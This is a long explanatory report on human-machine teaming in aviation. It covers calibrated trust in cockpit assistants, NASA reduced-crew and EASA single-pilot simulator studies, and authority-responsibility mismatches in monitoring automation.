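The captain in the example relies on the assistant for flying times but not for hospitals. This is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a machine as much as its performance at that task warrants. Trusting the assistant on everything, or being sceptical of it on everything, would have served her less well.

Pilots cannot judge how far to trust a machine the way they judge a colleague. Klein, Woods and colleagues observe that people often infer a teammate's thinking from their own, which usually fails with machines. Pilots therefore have to learn through training when to trust the machine. *Training Challenges in Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* recommends practising realistic scenarios and systematically exploring how the system fails, so that pilots learn to question its recommendations and override them when necessary. An instructor could give the diversion assistant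 an old weather report and see whether the crew notice. The crew should also practise correcting the assistant while it keeps working, because pilots who have only practised disconnecting it are likely to do that instead.

Pilots must also be willing to accept help. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues cite, first officers in poorly performing crews suggested more plans than those in successful crews, apparently to make up for weak leadership, and some captains ignored or dismissed their suggestions. A captain who does this may well dismiss a machine's suggestions too. Captains need practice with both correct and incorrect warnings, because teaching them to defer to the machine would lead them to trust it too readily.

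Four of Tokadlı and Dorneich's requirements are that training should suit the pilot's experience, teach a common operational language, continue during the mission, and include the human and the machine together as a team. EASA's present concept requires frozen models, so the machine could learn little about the pilot from training together. Tokadlı and Dorneich also point out that new pilots now learn by flying with experienced ones, an apprenticeship that single-pilot airliners would end.

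According to the National Academies, researchers know very little about training teams of people and AI, although they know a great deal about training human teams. *Training Challenges in Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* adds that there is no harmonised framework of the skills pilots need, and that AI systems behave differently from one aircraft type to another. Experience with one assistant could therefore give a pilot the wrong expectations of another.

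### Do designers want a teammate?

Some of the people building these systems are unsure whether they want one. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues asked twenty practitioners about this in JARVIS, an EU-funded project developing digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. The participants included engineers, managers and human-factors specialists. In a 25-minute workshop, they wrote down their own and their teams' concerns, then spent ten minutes in groups discussing an assistant that no one in the group was building.

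Two analysts sorted the resulting 103 statements into thirteen topics. Human-centred design, mainly how to present information without overwhelming the user, had the most mentions, with 15. Trust had 11 and interaction 10, while task-sharing, situation awareness and teams had only 4 each. These counts are rough, since the session was short, groups were competing for a badge by listing the most challenges, and the analysts reached only moderate agreement on the topics. Still, the practitioners were evidently more concerned with an assistant's usability than with its role as a colleague.

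One developer at the workshop asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" Others described their current applications as "a clever tool delivering information" and saw several steps between that and a teammate. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues relied partly on these comments when they concluded that current automation is insufficient for teaming. Tokadlı and Dorneich had reached the same conclusion two years earlier. The workshop is good evidence of how developers see their own unfinished products, but it did not test whether any existing system could meet the conditions for teamwork.

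The choice between a teammate and a smart system matters most when goals change. A smart system can wait for the captain to enter a new priority, but a teammate would have to detect the change itself. If it infers the wrong priority, it could direct the crew to the wrong airport and give a convincing explanation for doing so.

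## What have tests of human–machine teams shown?

Pilots and dispatchers in simulators have generally liked machines designed as teammates, but there is much less evidence that these machines make crews perform better. The hardest test is whether a machine can make up for a missing second pilot. A European study concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet demonstrate this with today's cockpits, even during cruise.

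### NASA's reduced-crew experiments

NASA began its work on reduced-crew operations with a meeting of experts on whether one pilot could fly an airliner. According to *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, two problems came up repeatedly: a lone pilot might have too much to do, and the flight would lose the redundancy of two pilots. The experts suggested more automation on board or more help from people elsewhere, and NASA later tested both in six experiments.

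| Experiment | Participants | What they tried | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 two-pilot crews | Flying side by side and from separate stations | Separated pilots seemed less sure who was doing what |
| 2 | 18 two-pilot crews | Flying side by side, and with the first officer at a ground station | Crews shared more relevant information when displays showed each pilot's role |
| 3 | 35 airline pilots | Helping a troubled flight from the ground, with or without having followed it beforehand | No difference in performance |
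| 4 | 5 dispatchers, 5 pilots | Monitoring many aircraft with new alerts and a flight-planning aid | They liked the tools but did not always understand the advice |
| 5 | 4 dispatchers, 2 pilots | The ground station with and without teaming features | They preferred the teaming features, and their workload was lower |
| 6 | 12 airline pilots | A cockpit tablet with and without teaming features | They preferred the teaming features, but rated workload, awareness and trust no differently |

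The first experiment showed how much two pilots communicate without speaking. Pilots at separate stations had to ask questions such as "Do I have the aircraft or do you?" For the next experiment, NASA added shared charts, video and displays of who was responsible for what.

In that experiment, the person at the ground station was also re-routing other aircraft around storms, and stopped doing so when the captain asked for help. The researchers concluded that anyone helping a flight in difficulty should hand their other flights to someone else. But reduced-crew operations save money only if one person on the ground normally looks after several aircraft, so an airline would need somebody available to take those flights.

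In the third experiment, pilots who took over a troubled flight after a one-line message performed as well as those who had already been following the flight. This suggests that good displays can bring a newcomer up to date quickly, though an experiment of this size could miss a small effect of prior knowledge.

### Why NASA turned to teamwork

By the fourth experiment, NASA's ground station had software that monitored the weather, clearances and aircraft systems and listed the most urgent problems first. It also had a flight-planning aid, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which recommended diversion airports and showed the risks at each one. Participants found the planner useful, but one said, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing", and relied more on personal judgement as a result. The station's synthetic voice also played while people were talking.

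Battiste and colleagues say that this kind of distrust emerged as they added automation, and led them to try making the automation act more like a teammate, with crew resource management as their model. Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain the comparison in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. As aircraft became more reliable in the 1960s and 1970s, crews accounted for most new accidents, and the industry responded by training pilots to work together. Shively and colleagues argue that automation is now capable enough to need similar treatment, but still fails badly outside the conditions its designers expected.

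One crew resource management technique is "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot announces an action before taking it, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. A machine could take either role. The analogy is reasonable, but the success of crew resource management with human crews does not show that it will work with a machine.

NASA rebuilt the planning aid around three principles. People should be able to see the reasons for its advice, they should be able to exchange information with it, and a person should make the final decision. The operator began by choosing one of thirteen "plays", each a prepared plan for a particular kind of problem. The play gave the aid priorities, such as arrival time or the services available at an airport, and displayed a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the machine's in blue.

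Sliders showed how much weight each priority carried. An operator who thought an early arrival mattered more than services could move the sliders and see how the recommended airports changed. This is a basic version of what the captain in the Nebraska example did by saying "Hospital comes first". The operator has more to do, because they must translate the situation into slider positions, but the machine doesn't have to interpret a casual remark.

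### What the teaming features achieved

In the fifth experiment, six people each trained for 3.5 hours and then worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming features and one without. They followed about 30 aircraft at a time and handled six diversions in each scenario. They preferred the version with the features and rated their workload lower. Measurements of where they looked and for how long were consistent with those ratings. Apart from these eye measurements, Battiste and colleagues report only the participants' opinions, although they also collected objective data.

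They then put the features on a tablet in a flight simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the features and three without. The pilots clearly preferred having them, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ between the two conditions. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that pilots reported a lower workload. Perhaps some did so in their comments, but the comparison of ratings is better evidence.

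Pilots' preferences matter because pilots may ignore equipment they dislike. But to show that the teaming features improved performance, NASA would have had to report whether pilots chose better airports, decided faster or caught more of the planner's mistakes. The experiments also tested the features together, so they cannot show whether the sliders, the plays or the alerts caused the participants' enthusiasm.

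### A machine in the crew

Other researchers have measured performance more directly. In 2022, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues reviewed 76 experimental papers in which people worked interdependently with a machine that had its own role and some independence. The experiments varied the machine, the team's make-up, the task, the people, their training and how the team communicated. The reviewers found some results clear and consistent, but wanted much more research on why a particular change makes a team work better or worse. In experiments that compared the two, all-human teams often did better than human–machine teams.

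*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, is one of the best-known comparisons. In a simulation, teams of three operated an uncrewed aircraft to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator and photographer were people, while the pilot was a computer program, an inexperienced person or an experimenter acting as a skilled pilot. There were ten teams for each kind of pilot.

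Teams with the synthetic pilot did as well on the overall mission as teams with an inexperienced human pilot, but processed each target less efficiently. Teams with the skilled pilot did better than both on the other measures. The mission score alone would therefore not have shown a weakness in how the teams with the synthetic pilot worked together.

For an airline, the skilled pilot is the more relevant comparison, because a first officer is a trained professional. But the synthetic pilot predates today's language models by several years and communicated by typed messages. A newer system would probably interpret its crewmates' messages better, though only a repeat of the comparison would show whether the crew also coordinated better.

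### Taking away the second pilot

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led an EASA-commissioned study of reduced-crew airline flights, and the German Aerospace Center ran the simulator experiments. The main proposal was *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which two pilots are on board but one can sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. Separately, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) considers flights with only one pilot on board throughout.

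The central question in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) was whether flying this way could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. The researchers first described how two pilots handle situations ranging from a routine radio call to a fire, then asked what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

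#### Nine crews in an A350

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios, for a total of 18 runs. In every run, the captain left the cockpit to "rest", and the other pilot flew alone until deciding to call the captain back. To allow for grogginess after sleep, the captain was not supposed to touch anything or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

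In one scenario, a passenger fell ill on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. Cabin crew called the cockpit four times as the passenger became dizzy, lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill. Meanwhile Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport, closed because of strong crosswinds. Four pilots called the captain back after the first or second message, and five waited until the last. One of the five turned towards Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and discovered the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain.

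In the other scenario, a flight from Munich to San Francisco lost one hydraulic system, then another just as the captain returned. The pilots flying alone rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 during the same phase of the medical scenario. Two of the nine rated it 10. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning.

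In eight runs across the two scenarios, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport before the captain was allowed to take part. In four of those runs, the crew later changed the airport. Every run involved a reduced crew, so the tests don't show how often two alert pilots would have changed the airport in the same scenarios, or whether the four changes were errors that a second pilot would have prevented.

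A more worrying result has the same problem. After the hydraulic failures, three crews calculated their landing distance without the thrust reversers, which still worked. That ruled out the nearer airports, so they chose London, about an hour further away, despite the aircraft's advice to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether these crews had forgotten the reversers or wanted an extra margin of safety. They also could not tell whether having a pilot out of the cockpit played a part.

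The captains generally rated their own situation awareness higher than the pilots who had been flying rated theirs. The A350's displays may have brought the captains up to date quickly, as several of them said. But people cannot easily rate their own awareness when they don't know what they have missed.

#### Five crews in an A320

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, tested crews who arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. The captain flew while the first officer slept in his seat, wearing electrodes that recorded his sleep.

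For three crews, controllers announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, and the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine fire followed within three minutes. For the other two crews, the rest period ran its full 150 minutes, and the fire came 40 minutes after it ended. The researchers timed each crew's response:

| Average time from the fire warning | First officer just woken (3 crews) | First officer fully back on duty (2 crews) |
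|---|---|---|
| Pressing the fire button | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| Releasing the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Releasing the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Clearing the fire warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The urgent actions took almost the same time in both groups. The last step, clearing the warning, took longer with a newly woken first officer, but it is not urgent, and one crew that took 11 minutes accounts for much of the gap. The researchers had planned to test ten crews, each in both conditions, but could not recruit enough pilots. With only five crews, they could not test whether any difference was statistically significant.

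One of the newly woken first officers decided that he was not fit to act, so his captain did both pilots' tasks and checked his own work as well as he could. The crew completed the procedure, but the times do not reflect the loss of the cross-check that makes two pilots safer than one.

Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One said that an exhausted captain might be a bigger problem in an emergency than a first officer who had just woken up.

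### What a second pilot provides

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, partly because of things a second pilot does almost without trying.

One job of a second pilot is to notice when the other can no longer fly. In an older simulator study that the researchers cite, crew members took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation, and times ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes. Cameras and other sensors can pick up some signs, such as closing eyes, but the researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Software that looks for illogical inputs would help little in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not need to touch anything for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that would be much slower than having someone in the next seat, and some cargo flights have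 no cabin crew.

A machine could also cross-check predictable actions, such as shutting down an engine, and warn the pilot if it is the wrong one. The researchers found no technology that could check every decision, and choosing where to divert is one of the harder ones to check. A suitable planning aid might have warned the pilot who turned towards Lisbon that the airport was closed, but it would be harder for the aid to judge whether a longer runway justified an extra hour of flying.

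A sleeping pilot also cannot help at once. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, and some emergencies leave almost no time. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act effectively. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the pilot flying must stay strapped in while the other rests. The researchers tested a rest period of two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average. Pilots in the A320 trial thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue. Shorter rest periods would help, but would give the resting pilot less sleep.

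These findings do not show that flying with one pilot in cruise must be less safe. Manufacturers had told the researchers that new aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support the handover between pilots, but had not supplied details, so Zon and Roelen could not judge how well those systems would work. EASA therefore limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs and the scope of the research, and a manufacturer could still try to show that single-pilot cruise is as safe with better equipment.

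### The manufacturers' case and the unions' case

According to Zon and Roelen, manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the other's absence. One pilot would begin resting only if the autopilot was engaged, the aircraft had no significant faults and the crew expected no trouble from weather or airspace. If that changed, the pilot flying would wake the other. Both pilots would remain on board and have more chance to rest.

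Current practice partly supports this argument. European guidance already allows one pilot to take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Two-pilot flights therefore do not always have two alert pilots at the controls. The manufacturers' proposal would make the absence much longer and make it routine.

The unions base their case on the value of the second pilot. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, said the study's key finding "could not be clearer", according to FLYER. It believes the single-pilot concept has stalled, at least for now. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* carries a pilots' statement, which its headline credits to IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations. The statement similarly calls the result "not a final verdict" but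 warns against compromising safety for "commercial convenience".

The commercial pressure is real, although unions have an obvious interest in keeping pilots' jobs and manufacturers in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots. One aim of the proposal is to reduce the number of pilots that long-haul flights need, but Zon and Roelen expect little economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer. A flight might then depend on both pilots getting their planned sleep. Pilots in the A350 trial feared that, in that case, waking a colleague would mean the flight could not reach its destination within the legal limits, which would be a strong reason to delay waking them.

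EASA's timetable has moved closer to the unions' position. In January 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that EASA had postponed its decision by three years. When the study came out that June, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) called the result expected, because EASA had already made clear that cockpits would have to change first.

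### Which results would carry over to airline flights?

The mistakes in the A350 trial are relevant to airlines even though only nine crews took part. One pilot turned towards a closed airport, which shows that an experienced professional working alone can make this mistake. A regulator would need a much larger trial to estimate how often it would happen.

Captains would probably also be hard to keep out of decisions on real flights. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain started helping before the 15 minutes were up, although the crew had just been briefed on the rule. A captain responsible for a real aircraft in trouble would have even more reason to step in. But the captains in these runs had been awake in a briefing room or coffee bar. A captain who had been asleep might break the same rule and make poor decisions.

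The workload ratings are harder to generalize. The pilots repeatedly said that the A350's automation had made the double hydraulic failure manageable, and that the failure would have been much harder to handle in older Airbus types. Early help from captains also reduced the workload, so even for the A350, the ratings may be too low for a flight on which the resting pilot followed the procedure.

Pilots might also wait longer to wake a colleague on a real flight. Some participants said they would, because on a real flight they could annoy a tired captain or disrupt the airline's schedule. Pilots on real flights could also be more or less tired than the A320 crews in the test. Those crews had slept little and could not have the coffee or sugary drinks they would normally use to stay alert, but knowing that researchers were watching may have made them more alert.

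NASA's results are useful mainly as advice to designers. Dispatchers and pilots wanted to see and change the planner's priorities, and airline crews would very likely want the same. A 15-minute scenario cannot show whether crews would still move the sliders after a year of routine flights or simply accept the top recommendation.

EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. Those flights would allow a direct comparison that the simulator trials lacked. An airline could record how often a monitoring system detected a drowsy pilot or a wrong entry before the other pilot did, how often it missed one, and how many false alarms it gave. But pilots may behave differently when nobody is sitting beside them, so a system that performed well on those flights would also need testing with one pilot alone and the other actually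 asleep.

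## What happens when one agent acts and another answers for it?

When one agent carries out a task and another answers for the outcome, the second has to find out what the first is doing, check it and be ready to step in. Researchers call this an *authority–responsibility mismatch*. The extra work does not appear in a plan that shows only who performs each task, so designers can easily overlook it. Every autopilot creates a mismatch, because the pilot in command answers for an altitude that the machine is holding. Neogi and colleagues link a rise in mismatches to machines taking over functions from people.

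### Woods's double bind

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, credit David Woods with first identifying mismatches between authority and responsibility. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a hypothetical computer program that gives expert advice. The user starts a session, the program asks for data and offers a solution, and the user either acts on it or overrides it. The program's designers have concentrated on making its solutions usually correct and have left the user to fetch the data and catch the bad answers.

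The user is responsible for the result and in principle can always overrule the program. Woods doubted that this authority was real. Someone who can only accept or reject an answer cannot steer the reasoning behind it. Some users may come to reject everything, perhaps after finding grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others may accept everything because the consequences of wrongly overriding it are too serious. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind". In both cases the user has stopped judging individual answers, which was the reason for having a responsible person there.

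The captain over Nebraska was close to this position when her diversion assistant gave her only scores. She accepted its first choice and had to answer for that when the crosswind made the airport unusable. If she had overruled it and the patient had died, she would also have had to explain why she ignored the software.

Woods pointed out that someone who refers a problem to a human specialist generally hands over authority and responsibility together, and the specialist becomes the main problem solver. A captain cannot do this with a machine because, by Pritchett's rule, she remains responsible.

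A conscientious user could solve the problem independently and compare answers. That protects against some of the machine's errors, but it means doing the work twice, and it is harder if the user has lost practice. Woods quotes an account of circuit designers whose software lays out a circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer doesn't know why the software put everything else where it did, so he has to rethink the whole layout to connect the last five. A pilot who takes over a half-finished manoeuvre from a machine may face a similar problem, with less time to solve it.

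Woods was arguing about design and his program was imaginary, though he cited reports of the double bind among users of simpler decision aids and in automated industrial control. He also wrote that researchers knew very little about how well people can spot another decision maker's mistakes.

Woods used "authority" to mean the power to overrule the machine, whereas Ijtsma and colleagues use it to mean having to execute the task. This changes the problem slightly. Woods's user has too little real power over the answer. In the later sense, a captain may have full power to disconnect the autopilot and still face a mismatch, because someone has to do the checking that tells her when to disconnect it.

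### The work that doesn't show on the chart

Suppose a controller is guiding a line of aircraft towards a runway and choosing each one's speed. A new procedure lets the crews choose their own speeds to stay 60 seconds behind the aircraft ahead. On a chart of who does what, the controller has lost a task, but *Computational Assessment of Different Air-Ground Function Allocations* (IJtsma, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) notes that the controller may still be responsible for a smooth flow of traffic. If so, the controller has to know what interval each crew is trying to keep, watch whether any aircraft is closing on the one ahead, and step in if one is.

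Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility*, explains why monitoring another agent's work can take so much effort. The person responsible is looking for rare failures and cannot know when one will happen, so they must keep monitoring at some level all the time. People are generally not good at passive monitoring. Monitoring also requires the same information as the task itself, or something equivalent, which often has to come from the agent doing the task. Intervening may mean doing the task again, and deciding whether to intervene is often difficult and urgent.

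Dividing tasks between two agents rarely separates their responsibilities cleanly. *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations* (2016) describes allocations as "not absolute", because some agents typically remain responsible for monitoring what others do.

### Three arrivals at Schiphol

Ijtsma and colleagues wanted to measure this hidden work before anyone had built the equipment or trained the people. They simulated three aircraft arriving at runway 18R at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, one from the west and two from the east, with the two streams merging before landing. The leading aircraft flew a continuous descent planned for efficiency. The other two used interval management, adjusting their speed to keep a set time behind the aircraft ahead. The four agents in the simulation were three flight crews and one controller.

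The researchers used a program called Work Models that Compute, which describes the work separately from whoever does it. They could therefore move a task from the controller to a crew without changing how the task was done. Bhattacharyya, who used the same program and scenario in his thesis, explains how it runs:

1. The program keeps a list of actions, such as entering a new airspeed, in the order in which they are due.
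2. It gives the next action to the agent with authority for it, who performs it.
3. It checks which agent is responsible for that action. If it is a different agent, the program immediately creates a monitoring action for the responsible one.
4. It records a need for information transfer whenever an agent requires a value, such as a commanded speed, that another agent has set.

Nobody has to guess in advance where monitoring will be necessary, because it emerges as the simulated flight goes on.

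The researchers sorted the actions into eight groups. They distinguished *management*, which is mostly deciding what the aircraft should do, from *control*, which is making it happen. For example, working out the right speed is speed management, while entering that speed in the aircraft's automatic flight system is speed control. They then tested five ways of dividing the groups, moving more of them from the controller to the crews each time:

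| Allocation | Groups that move to the crews at this step | Groups the crews now hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | Vertical profile control, lateral control, and aircraft configuration (such as flaps and landing gear) | 3 |
| 3 | Speed control | 4 |
| 4 | Lateral profile management | 5 |
| 5 | Vertical profile management, speed management, and management of unusual situations | 8 |

During the descent into Denver, the controller gave the clearances and the crew carried them out, which is roughly the third allocation. Under the first allocation, the controller would fly every aircraft from the ground.

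The researchers used the same five patterns for responsibility and combined each allocation of authority with each allocation of responsibility, which gave 25 combinations. The crews keep every group from one step to the next, so the number of mismatched groups is the difference between the number they perform and the number they answer for. If the crews perform five groups and answer for three, the two mismatched groups are speed control and lateral profile management, and the controller has to monitor both.

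| | Crews answer for 0 | Answer for 3 | Answer for 4 | Answer for 5 | Answer for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crews perform 0** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| **Perform 3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Perform 4** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Perform 5** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Perform 8** | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Only the five combinations on the diagonal have no mismatch, and across all 25 an average of just under three groups are mismatched. The crews monitor the controller in the combinations above the diagonal, and the controller monitors the crews in those below it. In the bottom left corner, the crews do everything and the controller answers for everything, so all eight groups are mismatched.

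### What the simulation found

Even one mismatched group can keep a controller busy. In Ijtsma and colleagues' timeline of the controller's actions for a single combination, heavy monitoring begins 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the run. The controller's workload also had high peaks between 350 and 480 seconds, so the last burst of monitoring began just as the busiest period ended. With slightly different arrival times, that burst might have fallen within the busiest period.

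The paper is inconsistent about which combination this was. According to the text, the crews performed four groups and answered for three, so they set their own speeds while the controller answered for the result. According to the caption, the controller set the speeds and the crews answered for them. The text must be right, because the controller would have had nothing to monitor under the caption's combination.

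Moving tasks between the crews and the controller did not change the total number of tasks, but mismatches added monitoring. In the two corner cases with eight mismatched groups, Bhattacharyya found there could be as many monitoring actions as original ones, doubling the total work.

Ijtsma and colleagues concluded that the total demand on an agent depends more on what it is responsible for than on what it has authority to do. The rules of the simulation make it hard to see why responsibility should matter more. An agent's total includes every action it performs or answers for, counting an action once if it does both. A crew therefore has five groups of actions to deal with whether it performs all five and answers for three of them, or performs three and answers for all five.

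The rules do support a more modest version of the conclusion, which is that a controller who answers for all eight groups has to deal with all eight, even if the crews perform every one of them. Handing over a task while keeping responsibility for it does not reduce that number. A designer who looks only at authority would expect the controller in the bottom left corner to be idle.

Leaving monitoring aside, the need for information was greatest when the crews and the controller shared the work about equally, because each then depended on values the other had set. An agent that did everything had no need to ask. Mismatches between who performed a task and who answered for it added to the need for information. When the controller performed every task and the crews answered for all of them, the crews had to get everything they needed for monitoring from the ground.

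Bhattacharyya also tried a deliberately bad allocation, which split closely related actions between air and ground, with a mismatch on every action. For instance, the ground calculated the distance to the runway, and the crew waited for that figure before starting the descent. This allocation required air and ground to exchange far more information, and Bhattacharyya noted that exchanges in such quick succession would be particularly sensitive to communication delays.

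An unusual event could also shift monitoring work to a crew that had done nothing to cause the event. In one version of the scenario, the aircraft from the west asked to land first, as a medical flight might, and the other two had to take a longer path. Bhattacharyya examined this case with the controller setting speeds and managing the lateral path, and the crews responsible for both. Normally, the crew from the west did extra monitoring for a time while settling into place behind the leader. When that crew had priority, the extra monitoring fell to the crew of the first aircraft from the east.

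### Perfect agents

The simulated agents were designed to act instantly and without mistakes, and the responsible agent checked every relevant action as soon as it happened. The monitoring actions were placeholders that showed someone would have to check, but not what the check involved. Each action counted as one unit of work, whether it was lowering the landing gear or changing the order of the arrivals.

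These simplifications meant that the controller and the crews performed a task in exactly the same way, so any difference between two runs had to come from the allocation. Ijtsma and colleagues wanted to find problems in the operation itself, which training or skill would not remove, while the design was still cheap to change. But because tasks were always performed the same way, the aircraft flew equally well under every allocation, so the results cannot show which one is safest.

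The monitoring counts could be too high or too low. A real controller would probably glance at the spacing occasionally instead of checking each change of speed, and so would do less monitoring than the simulated one. But judging whether a crew has chosen a sensible way around a storm takes much longer than a glance, and the counts include no interventions.

A bigger gap for anyone interested in human–machine teams is that the simulation treated each crew and its flight management system as a single agent, and did the same with the controller and the software on the ground. It therefore counted mismatches between the cockpit and the control room, but not those between a pilot and an autopilot. It also left the physical flying of the aircraft out of the allocation and assigned it to a separate agent, which updated it a hundred times a second.

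Checking every action would be impractical at that speed. A pilot who answers for the autopilot checks the results of its actions, such as the altitude and heading, rather than each movement of the control surfaces. Designers who apply the method to a pilot and a machine would first have to decide which results the pilot should check and how often. Bhattacharyya expected later studies to list each pilot and each automatic system as a separate agent, which would make those decisions unavoidable.

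### A failing battery

Pritchett's group at Penn State later used Work Models that Compute to study how well monitoring would work, as well as how much of it there would be. Neogi and colleagues describe the case, a service that delivered cookies by small drones flying out of sight of their remote operators. In one simulated day, five electric drones carried out 30 missions, or 60 flights. The researchers gave one drone a degraded battery. If nobody noticed, that drone would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

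The program added monitoring wherever one agent acted and another was responsible. The researchers compared three levels of monitoring (basic, full and extended) under different ways of distributing the work and the information. For each one, they looked at how often the monitoring could detect the bad battery and how often it would raise a false alarm.

None of the checks was perfect. Their accuracy varied considerably with who had which information and when the check took place. Monitoring also gave the agents more work and required them to pass more information to each other.

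Suppose the operator sees only how much charge a drone has left when it lands, while a technician sees how the battery behaves on the charger. A low reading after landing could mean a failing battery or just a strong headwind. The operator can't tell which without the technician's information, and the technician may not know that anyone needs it.

The result also depends on what the monitor compares the battery with, such as an idealised model of a healthy battery or the job the drone has to do. A battery might fall well short of the model and still have plenty of energy for a short trip. The operator has to choose how much evidence is enough to ground a drone, and Woods had described checking a machine's advice in similar terms. Requiring less evidence catches more bad batteries but also grounds more healthy drones. Better information helps the operator catch more bad batteries and ground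 fewer healthy drones.

The timing result is more worrying for real operations. When agents had more to do, they delayed their monitoring, sometimes until it was too late to help. A battery check, for example, is mainly useful before take-off.

Neogi and colleagues point out that delaying the work itself has immediate consequences, whereas a missed check usually goes unnoticed as long as everything is going well. An operator who forgets to load a drone soon hears from a customer, but one who skips the battery check on 59 flights may never find out that the check mattered, and may reasonably conclude that skipping it was a good way to save time. A busy person is therefore likely to drop monitoring first.

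Airlines guard against this by making monitoring an explicit duty through crew resource management, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new operations might need something similar. A drone service could, for instance, keep a drone from leaving until someone confirms the battery check. Skipping the check would delay the delivery, so it would have an immediate consequence, as skipping any other task does. But someone in a hurry could confirm the check without doing it, and the service would have to accept some late deliveries.

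The study simulated only one kind of fault in one kind of operation. Neogi and colleagues don't give the detection rates, so it is unclear how far short of perfect the monitoring fell. Still, the study corrects an important assumption in the Schiphol work, that the responsible agent always checks on time. When agents have limits on how much they can do, a mismatch adds work and makes it less certain that the work will get done.

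### When is a mismatch acceptable?

Designers sometimes create mismatches on purpose. Bhattacharyya notes that when one agent acts and another answers for the result, the second can oversee the first and catch its errors. In a design with no mismatches, no agent would have another to catch its mistakes. Exchanging less information is more efficient, but an agent cannot check a task it receives no information about.

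The familiar example is a captain who lets the first officer fly an approach. This works because the operation is set up so that the captain can monitor the flying. The captain sits beside the first officer, sees the same instruments and hears the same radio. Monitoring is the captain's assigned role during the approach, so the captain has time for it, and the two-call procedure gives the captain a way to intervene.

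The arrangement is only as good as those provisions. The passenger announcement at 10,000 feet, for example, left the legal relationship between the two pilots unchanged but took one of them away from monitoring. A mismatch that is acceptable for most of a flight can become unacceptable during an interruption as short as thirty seconds.

Other mismatches can be judged in the same way, by asking whether the responsible person has the information, the time and the means to affect the outcome. The entries here are judgements about typical cases:

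| Who acts and who answers | Information | Time to check | Means to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer flies, captain answers | Same instruments and radio | Yes, as the captain's assigned role | A call, then taking control |
| Autopilot holds altitude, captain answers | Altitude and mode, but not always how close the autopilot is to its limits | Usually, in cruise | A new target, or disconnecting it |
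| Crews keep their own spacing, controller answers | Positions, but perhaps not what each crew intends | Depends on the traffic | An instruction by radio, which the crew must then carry out |
| Software dispatches drones, operator answers | Only what the designers send to the operator | Not when several drones need attention | Stopping the drone before take-off, with fewer options afterwards |
| Software recommends an airport, captain answers | Little, if it gives only scores | Enough to read the answer, perhaps not to rework it | Accepting or rejecting |

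The last case is Woods's double bind, and giving the captain more time would not resolve it. She needs reasons she can check and a way to change the priorities behind the ranking. In the spacing case, the controller mainly needs to know the crews' intentions, which a data link could supply. A designer would fix neither problem by telling the responsible person to monitor more carefully.

The number of agents one person supervises also matters. A captain supervises one first officer, while a remote operator may supervise several drones at once. Each check may be quick and each mismatch acceptable on its own, but the operator has to manage all of them together, as Feigh and Pritchett require. Monitoring in the Schiphol simulation came in bursts, so a daily average could also hide the minutes when one person has too much to check.

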